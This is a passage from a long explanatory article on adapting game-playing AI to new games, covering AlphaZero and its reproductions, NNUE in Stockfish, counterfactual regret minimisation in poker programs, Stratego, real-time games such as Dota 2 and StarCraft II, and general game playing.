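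Suppose the search has tried the centre column nine times, with an average result of 0.2, and an edge column once, with a result of 0.1. The network gives the centre a probability of 0.4 and the edge 0.1. With c at 1.5, the centre scores 0.39 and the edge 0.34, so the search tries the centre again. With c at 5, the centre scores 0.83 and the edge 0.89, so the search tries the edge.

DeepMind did not publish its value of c with AlphaGo Zero or in the first AlphaZero paper. When Facebook's researchers rebuilt AlphaZero for Go, they settled on 1.5 after preliminary experiments (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *ELF OpenGo*). In shortened training runs, 1.5 clearly beat 0.5 and 5. The engineer can start with 1.5, though nobody knows in advance whether a value that suits Go will suit Connect Four.

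Another setting, a noise parameter, depends on the game more predictably. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. Silver and colleagues scaled the noise parameter in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and 0.3 × 35 is roughly 10, so the same rule gives about 10 / 7, or 1.4, for Connect Four with its seven moves.

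The engineer then discards the old weights and trains a new network from random ones. The training code stays as it was. For each position in a self-play game, it compares the network's predicted result v with the actual result z, and the network's move probabilities p with the search's preferences π, which come from how often the search tried each move. It then adjusts the weights w to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖w‖².

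The first term is large when the network misjudges who will win. The second is large when the network disagrees with the search. The third keeps the weights small. The method works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. The network improves by imitating the search, and a better network then improves the search. Search can add a great deal of strength. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network without search. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four.

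Nothing in the formula refers to a board, so it needs no changes for Connect Four.

### Finding the faults

A wrong rule does not show up in training. If the engineer's code misses diagonal wins, both sides of the self-play games will learn Connect Four without diagonals, and every training graph will look normal. She therefore has to test the rules engine by itself, for example by counting the possible sequences of moves. Each of the first six moves can go in any of seven columns, so there should be 7⁶ = 117,649 sequences of six moves. There should be 7⁷ − 7 = 823,536 sequences of seven, because seven of the shorter sequences put all six discs in one column and fill it. Any other total means that discs are falling wrongly or that full columns still accept them. To test the check for wins, she can place four discs on each of the 69 possible winning lines in turn.

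The trained network's play is unusually easy to judge because Connect Four has been solved. James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in 1988 that the first player can always win by starting in the centre. Free solvers give the correct result for any position, so she can count the network's mistakes exactly.

Chess and Go have no such answer key, so programmers have to compare a network with other players, including its own earlier versions. These comparisons can be misleading. Tian and colleagues point out that a self-play rating rises whenever the newest network beats the one just before it, even if the newest network has become worse against older ones. Their own network lost strength for a stretch of its training, and the decline showed up in a tournament among all the saved versions but not in the self-play rating.

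They also found a self-reinforcing fault. Early in training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, which left less variety in the games it learned from. They fixed this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. Faults like these come from the method and can occur in any game, which is one reason moving a program takes longer than writing nine functions.

### How DeepMind took Go out of AlphaGo

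DeepMind did the same job on a far larger scale, but it started from a program that was harder to adapt. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had Go-specific elements throughout its design.

The original AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves, first trained to predict the moves of human experts, and another to predict the winner. Its search also evaluated positions by quickly playing games from them to the end, using a simpler set of probabilities to choose moves. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games and the quick playouts, merged the two networks into one, and gave it only the positions of the stones as input, without hand-designed features.

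AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, where the older program had taken months. Only part of this improvement came from removing human knowledge. A better type of network was worth over 600 Elo points in a separate comparison, and merging the networks that chose moves and evaluated positions was worth about another 600. To test the effect of the human games separately, the researchers trained a network of the same design on them. The self-taught program beat that network within a day of training.

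Several parts of AlphaGo Zero were still specific to Go. Its training used all eight rotations and reflections of the board, and its search randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it. It predicted only wins and losses, because Go has no draws under the rules DeepMind used. Its designers had also tuned its search settings on Go.

AlphaZero removed AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific assumptions. It predicts an average result, so a draw can count as 0, and it ignores symmetry even in Go, where symmetry holds. DeepMind kept AlphaGo Zero's settings for every game without retuning them. It also dropped a routine in which each new network had to win 55 per cent of its games against the current best before it could generate training games. Tian and colleagues compared the two routines by training small networks for 12 hours with each, and the network trained AlphaZero's way won all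 100 games against the other. They had expected this because AlphaZero's routine spends no time waiting.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the AlphaZero paper, that AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Giving up the use of board symmetry therefore did little lasting harm, although it left the program with one-eighth as many training positions.

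Four things still differed between chess, shogi and Go: the rules, the encoding, the exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. DeepMind also counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, but scored long games of Go. All three networks trained for 700,000 steps on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program to beat | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version) |
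| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| TPUs playing training games | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| TPUs adjusting the network | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Processor time for self-play, in TPU-hours | 45,000 | 60,000 | 1,560,000 |

The last row multiplies the number of self-play chips by the full training time. The December 2017 preprint instead reports 64 TPUs adjusting the network and 34 hours of training for Go. The two versions must describe different Go runs, since the run in the later version took nine times as long for the same number of steps. A quoted "AlphaZero training time" for Go is therefore ambiguous without the version.

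AlphaZero's few hours of chess training used 45,000 TPU-hours, which is about five years on a single chip. In 1,000 chess games at tournament speeds, it beat Stockfish 155 times and lost six. In shogi, it won 91 per cent of its games against Elmo.

### What it costs to repeat the work

DeepMind released neither its Go code nor its trained networks, so other teams had to start from the papers. Their work is a useful comparison because they stayed with Go, which meant all their effort went into reproducing the method rather than adapting it to new rules.

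A team of researchers built the first version of ELF OpenGo in a few months, starting in early 2018 and announcing a working program on 2 May (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). It won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. But the researchers had changed the code while the network was training, so nobody, including them, could have reproduced it. For the 2019 paper, they trained a second network from scratch, using 2,000 graphics processors to play the games and eight more to adjust the weights. The network became superhuman in nine days, and training finished after 16 days and about 20 million games.

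The team reproducing AlphaZero did not have to write the game, because it already had a Go engine, DarkForest, and a general platform for training game players. The effort went into running thousands of games at once and working out details missing from DeepMind's description. Besides the search constant, the team had to guess how many past games AlphaZero kept for training and how strongly its parallel searches steered away from one another. According to Tian's slides on the project, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, generating AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games on one graphics processor would have taken 15.5 years.

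*Minigo* (2019) describes a reproduction that used less compute, training for ten days on 800 TPUs. The resulting program played evenly with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another free Go program. The project had a head start because it grew out of MuGo, Brian Lee's earlier version of the first AlphaGo.

### How other teams moved programs between games

Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, got the computing power he needed by asking volunteers to run self-play games on their own machines. In January 2018, a month after the AlphaZero preprint, Gary Linscott announced a chess version, Leela Chess Zero. Linscott, a Stockfish developer, built the rules engine from Stockfish's code for representing positions and generating moves, but used none of its knowledge of how to play well. The network, the encoding and the training games all had to be new. In May 2019, Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish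 by 53.5 points to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs.

Stockfish's developers then borrowed an evaluation network from shogi. Yu Nasu had designed the small network, called NNUE, in 2018 to replace the handwritten evaluation function in shogi programs. It is fast enough for an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program recalculates only the part they affect. Shogi and chess programs already used much the same search, so Stockfish could use the network for evaluation and keep the rest of the program. Hisayori Noda adapted it to Stockfish, and the main Stockfish team adopted it in August 2020. The inputs had to change because chess has a smaller board and no captured pieces to put back, and the network had to be retrained on chess positions. In the developers' tests, the network added roughly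 90 Elo points, which means scoring about 63 per cent against the version without it.

Fairy-Stockfish, developed by Fabian Fichter, extends Stockfish's rules engine so that a user can define a chess variant in a settings file by specifying the board, how the pieces move and what counts as winning. The search then works on the new game without any training, because Fairy-Stockfish can fall back on general estimates of what pieces are worth. Adding a game this way takes less work than in any other case here, but only because Fichter and his contributors did the work beforehand, and only for games that their settings can describe. Playing a variant as well as Stockfish plays chess would still require training a network for it.

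These cases differ mainly in which part the programmers kept. Linscott applied the same learning method to a different game, while Noda kept the game and its search but changed the evaluation. In every case, programmers saved the most time where someone had already separated the part they needed from the game it was written for.

### Did AlphaZero start from nothing?

The title of the AlphaGo Zero paper claims mastery "without human knowledge", and its abstract describes the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was overstated. He described any mind, natural or artificial, with the formula

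cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small. AlphaGo Zero does not come close. Its programmers built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also chose convolutions, which suit Go because a pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it appears. The programmers knew what Go required, too. Most had worked on the first AlphaGo, and one of the paper's authors, Fan Hui, was a former European champion.

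Marcus compared AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no rules or tree search and received only the pixels, the score and a list of joystick moves. He suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its built-in rules and tree search. That is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it.

One of his examples of people using their knowledge of a game to configure the program is wrong. He cited DeepMind's decision to leave AlphaGo Zero's treatment of symmetry out of the chess experiments, but AlphaZero left it out of Go as well. Its designers removed this knowledge, which was correct and useful in Go, so that the same code could serve all three games.

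This suggests a reply to the rest of his argument: most of what DeepMind built in was common to every game. The tree search, network design and training formula were the same for chess as for Go. The convolutions suited chess poorly, because a pawn's moves depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move, but AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with them. The preprint lists the knowledge that varied between games, such as the rules and the typical number of legal moves, and none of it is advice on how to play.

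The reply answers the suspicion that people had slipped chess or Go strategy into the program, but AlphaZero is still not a blank slate. Chess, shogi and Go are alike in the ways that matter to a tree search: two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A search that alternates between the two players' moves builds in knowledge about games of this kind, even if it contains no knowledge specific to any one of them. Marcus allowed that AlphaZero's machinery might well be enough for such games and doubted only that it would be enough elsewhere.

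Marcus's list is more useful to an engineer than the slogan he attacked. When she moves to another board game, she can reuse unchanged whatever DeepMind built in for all board games, but she has to supply the rules and encoding for each new game.

### A doubt that events answered

After AlphaGo's success in 2016, the machine-learning researcher John Langford questioned in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* whether its method would extend even to other board games, if Monte Carlo tree search worked less well in them. Programmers had known for a decade that this kind of search, which AlphaGo used, was unusually effective in Go. Plaat recalls that it arrived in 2006 and did much better in Go than minimax, the method he and other games researchers had learned.

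Chess was such a game. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo search were much weaker than those using refined versions of minimax. Less than two years after Langford's post, AlphaZero used a Monte Carlo search to beat the best of the minimax programs.

The method did extend to other games, but DeepMind had changed it first. Langford described the search as evaluating positions by random playouts, and his reason for doubt was sound when he gave it. It no longer applied to later versions, because AlphaGo Zero had replaced the playouts with evaluations from a neural network.

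Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's neural network worked well with its search because the search averages the network's scores. A network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Minimax uses only the highest or lowest score at each step, so one such error can determine the score of the move under consideration. If AlphaZero has looked at 20 positions after a move and the network scores one of them 1 when it should be 0, the average is off by only 0.05. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stockfish later became much stronger when NNUE added a neural network to its minimax-style search.

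Researchers have also applied this kind of learning to other games. The AlphaZero preprint mentions that a similar method had already improved on the best programs for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Gwern Branwen's *‘AlphaGo’ directory*, an online reading list, includes later papers that apply AlphaZero-style learning to Othello and to Morpion Solitaire, a pencil-and-paper puzzle for one person. These results do not contradict Langford's broader claim that mastering Go was "quite far from everything".

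### The effort, case by case

Computing is the best-documented part of the effort, and human work is the worst. The AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo papers don't record how many hours people spent, so the table below uses the number of authors instead. This is a poor substitute, because some may have worked for years and others for a week. The Connect Four figures are guesses at what a competent programmer would need.

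| Case | Human work | New code | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses to Connect Four | One programmer | Seven short functions, a few settings | One home computer | A few days |
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | 17 authors; hours not published | Single network, simpler search, new training method | Self-play hardware not published | 3 days of training, or 40 for the strongest version |
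| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 13 authors; hours not published | Rules and encodings for chess and shogi; Go-specific parts removed | 5,016 TPUs for each game | 9 hours (chess), 12 hours (shogi), 13 days (Go) |
| ELF OpenGo, repeating AlphaZero for Go | 7 authors; a few months to the first version | Large-scale training system; Go engine reused | 2,008 graphics processors | 16 days of training |
| Minigo, repeating AlphaZero for Go | Hours not published | Training and monitoring system, built on MuGo | 800 TPUs | 10 days of training |
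| Leela Zero to Leela Chess Zero | Linscott and volunteers | Chess encoding; rules code reused from Stockfish | Volunteers' computers | 16 months from announcement to beating Stockfish in the championship final |
| NNUE from shogi to Stockfish | Nasu, Noda and the Stockfish team | New evaluation function; search kept | Training on chess positions | About two years from shogi design to adoption |
| Stockfish to Fairy-Stockfish | Fichter and contributors | General rules engine, then a settings file for each variant | No training needed for basic play | Immediate for variants the settings can describe |

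## What more is needed when the new game hides information or runs in real time?

In chess, Go and Connect Four, both players see the whole board, and the position stays the same while a program searches for a move. Poker hides each player's cards from the other. The video game StarCraft II hides most of the map and keeps running while a program searches.

An engineer could write a rules engine for poker much as she did for Connect Four. It would deal the cards, list the legal bets and work out who wins the pot. But if she connected the engine to AlphaZero's search, the program would play badly, however carefully she encoded the game.

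### Why a Go program's search fails at poker

Search in chess or Go relies on each position having a value that doesn't depend on how often a player would choose to enter it. A drawn endgame is a draw whether White heads for it in every game or in one game out of a hundred. But in poker, the value of a large bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a weak hand, because that determines what the opponent should conclude from it.

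*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The winner takes two points from the loser if either player chose scissors, and one point otherwise. To make it look like a game for a search program, suppose player 1 chooses first and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice.

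If the opponent plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, each choice earns on average:

rock: 2s − p

paper: r − 2s

scissors: 2p − 2r

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. The rules treat both players alike, so neither can expect more than zero at equilibrium. The opponent's probabilities must therefore keep all three lines at zero or below, so p is at least 2s, r is at most 2s, and p is at most r. These conditions can all hold only if p = r = 2s. The probabilities add up to one, so 5s = 1, and the equilibrium is 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors.

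Suppose that player 1 looks one move ahead and knows the exact equilibrium value of every position. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, rock earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, paper earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and scissors earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The search therefore gives player 1 no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to playing rock every time. But an opponent who notices that player 1 always plays rock can win a point per game with paper. Even if player 1 makes a smaller error and plays 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the opponent can earn 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per game with paper.

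Minimax does no better, because it assumes the opponent can see the program's move before replying. Under that assumption, rock loses one point and paper and scissors each lose two, so a minimax program always plays rock.

### Making beliefs part of the position

Brown and colleagues solve this by redefining what counts as a position. They imagine a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for her actual card.

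Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can update their estimates of which card each player holds. If a player announces that she always raises with an ace and raises one time in ten with a two, a raise makes each ace ten times as likely as each two. The two versions are strategically identical, but the second has no private information. Brown and colleagues call its positions *public belief states*. Each consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. These positions have values that a search can use, unlike the positions in the rock-paper-scissors search.

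The drawback is that a move now consists of 156 probabilities, three for each of the 52 cards. There are infinitely many such moves, so a search cannot try them one by one.

### Learning from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, is the standard way to find good probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Poker-Playing AIs Today, Skynet Tomorrow* explains that a regret is the difference between what a player got and what another choice would have earned. Suppose a player in the modified rock-paper-scissors game chooses rock, meets paper and loses a point. Paper would have earned zero and scissors would have earned two, so her regrets are 1 for paper and 3 for scissors. In the next round, she plays paper with probability 1/4 and scissors with probability 3/4. Both players keep adding up their regrets and adjusting their probabilities. Their strategies may change a lot from round to round,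 but their averages approach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Poker has many decision points, each defined by what a player can see: her own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. CFR handles them all together.

1. Start with equal probabilities for the legal actions at every decision point.
2. Calculate what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. Weight the result by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, as if the player herself had been trying to reach it. This is the "counterfactual" part.
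3. Subtract what the player's current strategy earns there, and add the difference to the action's running total of regret.
4. Set new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, or make them equal if no total is positive.
5. Repeat for both players, and keep the average of all the strategies along the way.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will at least break even in the long run against any opponent. The calculation produces bluffing without anyone having to program it.

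CFR needs only the rules, so it is easy to move to another small game. In larger games, the obstacle is memory. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has more than 10¹⁴ decision points, and earlier forms of CFR would have needed about 262 terabytes of memory to solve it. A team at the University of Alberta essentially solved the game in 2015 with a faster version of CFR and compressed storage, using almost 5,000 processor cores for more than two months, according to Communications of the ACM.

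No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, has about 10¹⁶¹ situations. Programmers therefore solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar hands as the same and allows only a few bet sizes, and then translated the solution back to the full game. This approach brought back much of the game-specific work, because someone had to decide which hands counted as similar.

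### What DeepStack and Libratus added

Two programs beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em at around the same time. Both combined CFR with calculation during play.

DeepStack, from Alberta and two Czech universities, ran CFR a few moves ahead and used a neural network as its evaluation function. The network took as input the probability of every hand each player might hold and estimated the value of each hand. Its designers trained it on randomly generated poker situations, an approach Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by scattering stones on the board. To make this work, the designers added handcrafted features and used expert knowledge to choose more realistic situations.

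Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, began with a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, it solved the current situation in more detail. Between sessions, it added replies to bet sizes its opponents had used.

Solving one situation at a time is risky. In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose player 2's program estimates player 1's strategy slightly wrongly, as 0.41 rock, 0.40 paper and 0.19 scissors. The best reply to that strategy is to play paper every time, and a player 1 who knows this can win two points per game with scissors. Libratus's solver reduced this risk by accounting for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game.

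Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals in January 2017 and finished about $1.7 million in chips ahead, according to Quanta Magazine. The professionals had 20 days to look for a weakness and didn't find one they could exploit.

### One method for both kinds of game

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, applies AlphaZero's cycle of search and training to public belief states. It runs CFR a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the belief states where it stops. It stores the result as a training example, moves to one of those belief states and repeats the process until the game ends. When nothing is hidden, the belief state is just the board, and ReBeL works much like AlphaZero. Brown and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the method approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They tested it on poker and a dice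 game, but not on chess or Go.

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Average win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | Four top professionals | 120,000 | 147 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim, who did best of the four against Libratus | 7,500 | 165 |

The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of each hand, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of it per hand on average. The figures do not show which program is strongest, because the programs faced different opponents. Libratus and ReBeL did both play BabyTartanian8, an earlier computer champion. Libratus beat it by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand and ReBeL by 9. This is some evidence that making ReBeL more general made it weaker, although the program that wins most from a weaker opponent need not be the better one. ReBeL still needed some poker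 knowledge, since its designers used typical bet sizes to limit it to at most nine actions at a time. Generating its training games took up to 1,024 graphics processors.

*Student of Games* (2021) describes a DeepMind program, first released as Player of Games, that uses a single algorithm to play chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position is usually secret. The algorithm uses "growing-tree" CFR, which starts with a small tree of possible continuations and extends it towards the most relevant ones while updating its regret values. This combines the selective growth of Monte Carlo tree search with CFR's treatment of hidden information.

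Student of Games gave up much of its strength at Go for this range, winning only about 0.5 per cent of its games against AlphaZero. At poker, it beat the program Slumbot by about 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45. The programs also differed in their training and computing power, so using one algorithm for all the games may not explain the whole gap. Like AlphaZero, Student of Games used a separate network for each game, so the one trained for poker could not play chess.

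### Stratego: too many possibilities to list

Public belief states work for hold'em because each player has only 1,326 possible two-card hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements above 10³³, which is too many for any program to store a probability for each.

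DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by searching very little. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how its network chose moves directly, with separate outputs for placing pieces, selecting one to move and deciding where to move it. DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online games site, and the former world champion Vincent de Boer wrote in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that its level of play surprised him. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, object that few top players still used Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

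Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, brought search back. One network arranges the pieces and another proposes moves. A third, the belief network, generates plausible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples some of these possibilities, plays out about 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probability of moves that did well, with a penalty for moving too far from the move network's original probabilities.

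Search helped only with that penalty. Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search, 2,218 with penalized search, and 1,733 with search but no penalty. The simulated continuations assume that both sides play like the move network, so without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of that network that real opponents don't share. The belief network mattered less. When the researchers replaced it with estimates that assumed random play, the rating fell only to 2,148.

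According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos played 20 games against four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him. This is good evidence of superhuman play, though 20 games against a person test for weaknesses less thoroughly than the training that produced KataGo's attackers.

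Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 in rented hardware, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos learned without human games, but its designers put a good deal of Stratego knowledge into its input encoding. The encoding has 487 planes, compared with AlphaZero's 119 for chess. Among other things, these planes record which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, and how each captured piece was lost. The team also wrote its own simulator to run millions of moves per second.

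The researchers used the same methods for three other games:

- Barrage Stratego has eight pieces a side instead of 40. Even this close relative needed new networks, a smaller design for choosing moves, different training settings and a shallower search. Training the networks that choose setups and moves took 12 days on four graphics processors.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team used network designs from earlier Hanabi research and set new records with two, three, four and five players.
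- In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, two players form a team against the third. Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs.

So the method carried over, while people still prepared each game and trained its networks separately.

### Playing against the clock

In the best-known programs for real-time games, a network chooses each action from what is currently visible and some memory of what happened earlier, without searching during play. This avoids the difficulty with AlphaZero's search, but much of the developers' work is then deciding what information the network receives, which actions it can take and which version of the game it plays.

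OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, in both games of their match. According to OpenAI's 2019 paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the program received about 16,000 numbers, such as the positions and health of visible units, instead of the pixels on a player's screen. It chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 7.5 times a second. Handwritten scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivered the items.

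OpenAI also restricted the game to 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. It rewarded the program for useful steps as well as for winning, because a single result after 45 minutes of play gives little guidance about thousands of decisions. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

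DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating human StarCraft II games and then trained in a league of programs. Unlike in ordinary self-play, some of these programs trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. According to Protothema's *DeepMind's AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*, AlphaStar beat professionals ten times in a row in January 2019 and then lost once. The versions that won could view all visible parts of the map at once, whereas the one that lost had to move a camera as people do. This suggests that the wider view helped, but the camera version had also trained for less time, and its opponent, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, had already played five games against AlphaStar.

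The version DeepMind published later that year used a camera and could make at most 22 actions in five seconds. Such limits matter because a machine could otherwise win through speed instead of better decisions. The program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players with each of the game's three races, but used a separate network for each. The league had 12 learning programs, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days.

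*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tests how many of these techniques a simpler game needs. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and move simultaneously every half-second. The researchers used no human games, no league and no reward except for the final result. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program won 189 of 256 games against the player the community considers the best ever. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder.

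A network with random weights almost never captures a distant enemy base, so the researchers first placed the bases two to six cells apart and gradually moved them farther apart. They also gave the network a record of earlier sightings and of changes in the opponent's total army and land.

The network had no separate belief network, but one part of it seemed to track the hidden base. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks and checked which block this part weighted most heavily. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, that block contained the base or was next to the block that did on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for random guesses. Like the chess probe results, this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the network used the information to choose its moves. But it suggests that ordinary training can produce something like a belief about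 hidden information without an algorithm designed for it.

### Keeping a network through changes to its game

Dota's publisher kept updating the game while OpenAI was training its network, and OpenAI kept changing the encoding and the network's design. Starting again each time would have taken too long, so the team developed a technique it called "surgery". Suppose that one layer of the network computes

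h = Wx + b

from its inputs x, and the engineers want to add new inputs y. They change the layer to

h = Wx + Vy + b

and set every weight in V to zero. The network initially plays exactly as it did before, and further training can then give the new inputs some influence. The engineers could enlarge the network in a similar way, by adding units whose outputs had no effect at first. Changes to the game itself were harder, because no such trick could preserve the network's skill if the right move had changed. For those, the team could introduce the new version gradually, in a growing share of the training games.

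OpenAI performed about twenty of these operations in ten months. It then trained a new network, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final design and version of the game. That took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI Five. Rerun eventually won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original.

Rerun's success suggests that a network can carry traces of earlier designs and game versions that hold it back. But Rerun benefited from settings that OpenAI had spent ten months finding, so its success doesn't show that surgery was a mistake. The team estimated that retraining after every major change would have stretched the project from ten months to about forty, though the team would probably have made fewer changes.

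Surgery is a real example of transfer, since the trained weights remained useful. But engineers planned each operation, and every version of the game was still Dota 2.

### A new algorithm or more engineering?

A game that involves chance but no hidden information requires little new theory. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta poker work, told Communications of the ACM that randomness is "not nearly as hard a problem" as hidden information. A backgammon program can average over the possible dice rolls, and such programs have beaten people for decades.

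When a game hides information, a program needs a new algorithm to keep searching as AlphaZero does. It has to work with beliefs and probabilities, as ReBeL does, or keep its search close to a trained strategy, as Ataraxos does. A designer who gives up search can use more standard training methods, as Straka and colleagues did, but those methods must still keep the program from becoming predictable. Ataraxos's designers found that if they relaxed the pressure to stay unpredictable too quickly during training, the program improved quickly at first and then became easy to exploit.

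Real-time play mostly adds engineering work. People have to build a fast simulator, decide how often the program may act, and give it a view of the game that is reasonably fair to human opponents. OpenAI Five, for example, learned with PPO, a general-purpose training method that OpenAI had published in 2017, two years before the match with OG.

Adding players causes a different theoretical problem. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an opponent's mistake can't hurt a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. With three players, one player's mistake can help the second and hurt the third, even if the third follows an equilibrium strategy. Programs can still do well without that protection. Pluribus, another program by Brown and Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

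## Can one system learn many games without being rebuilt for each?

Student of Games uses a single algorithm with a separate network for each of four games. It could count as one system if only the algorithm has to stay the same, or as four if the network does too.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts game-playing systems by what they reuse when the game changes. This suggests four claims about how general a system is, listed here from weakest to strongest.

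| Claim | Examples | What changes with each game |
|---|---|---|
| The same learning method works on several games | AlphaZero; its successor MuZero | Encoding, some settings, trained network |
| The same method works with the same settings | DQN on Atari games; DreamerV3, which learns a model of each game | Trained network |
| One trained network plays several games | Gato and Multi-Game Decision Transformers, both from 2022 | Nothing, for games in its training |
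| One trained network plays a game it has never met | Video-game agents such as SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen, to a limited extent | Nothing, or some further training |

The order does not reflect how well a system plays. For example, AlphaZero supports only the weakest claim, but it plays its three games better than any person.

Programs from an older family have played games that are new to them in public competitions since 2005. They don't fit the table because most of them have no trained network.

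### Programs that get the rules just before play

In *general game playing*, a program receives the rules of a game only just before play begins. One of the earliest examples was Barney Pell's Metagamer, from 1992, which Plaat describes as playing chess-like games from a formal definition of their rules. Pell had another program generate the games, so nobody could tune Metagamer for a particular game before it existed. Metagamer had to work out for itself what mattered in each game.

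Interest in general game playing grew after Deep Blue's victory, when critics complained that programmers had to start again for every game. According to IEEE Spectrum, Michael Genesereth of Stanford University, who helped found the field, asked whether the intelligence lay in the program or in the programmer who had understood the rules and devised the procedure. His question is similar to Etzioni's complaint about human work. General game playing was an attempt to remove the programmer's role.

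Genesereth's group created the *Game Description Language*, which expresses rules as statements in formal logic. Two rules for noughts and crosses might look like this:

```
(<= (legal ?player (mark ?square))
    (true (empty ?square))
    (true (turn ?player)))

(<= terminal
    (line ?player))
```

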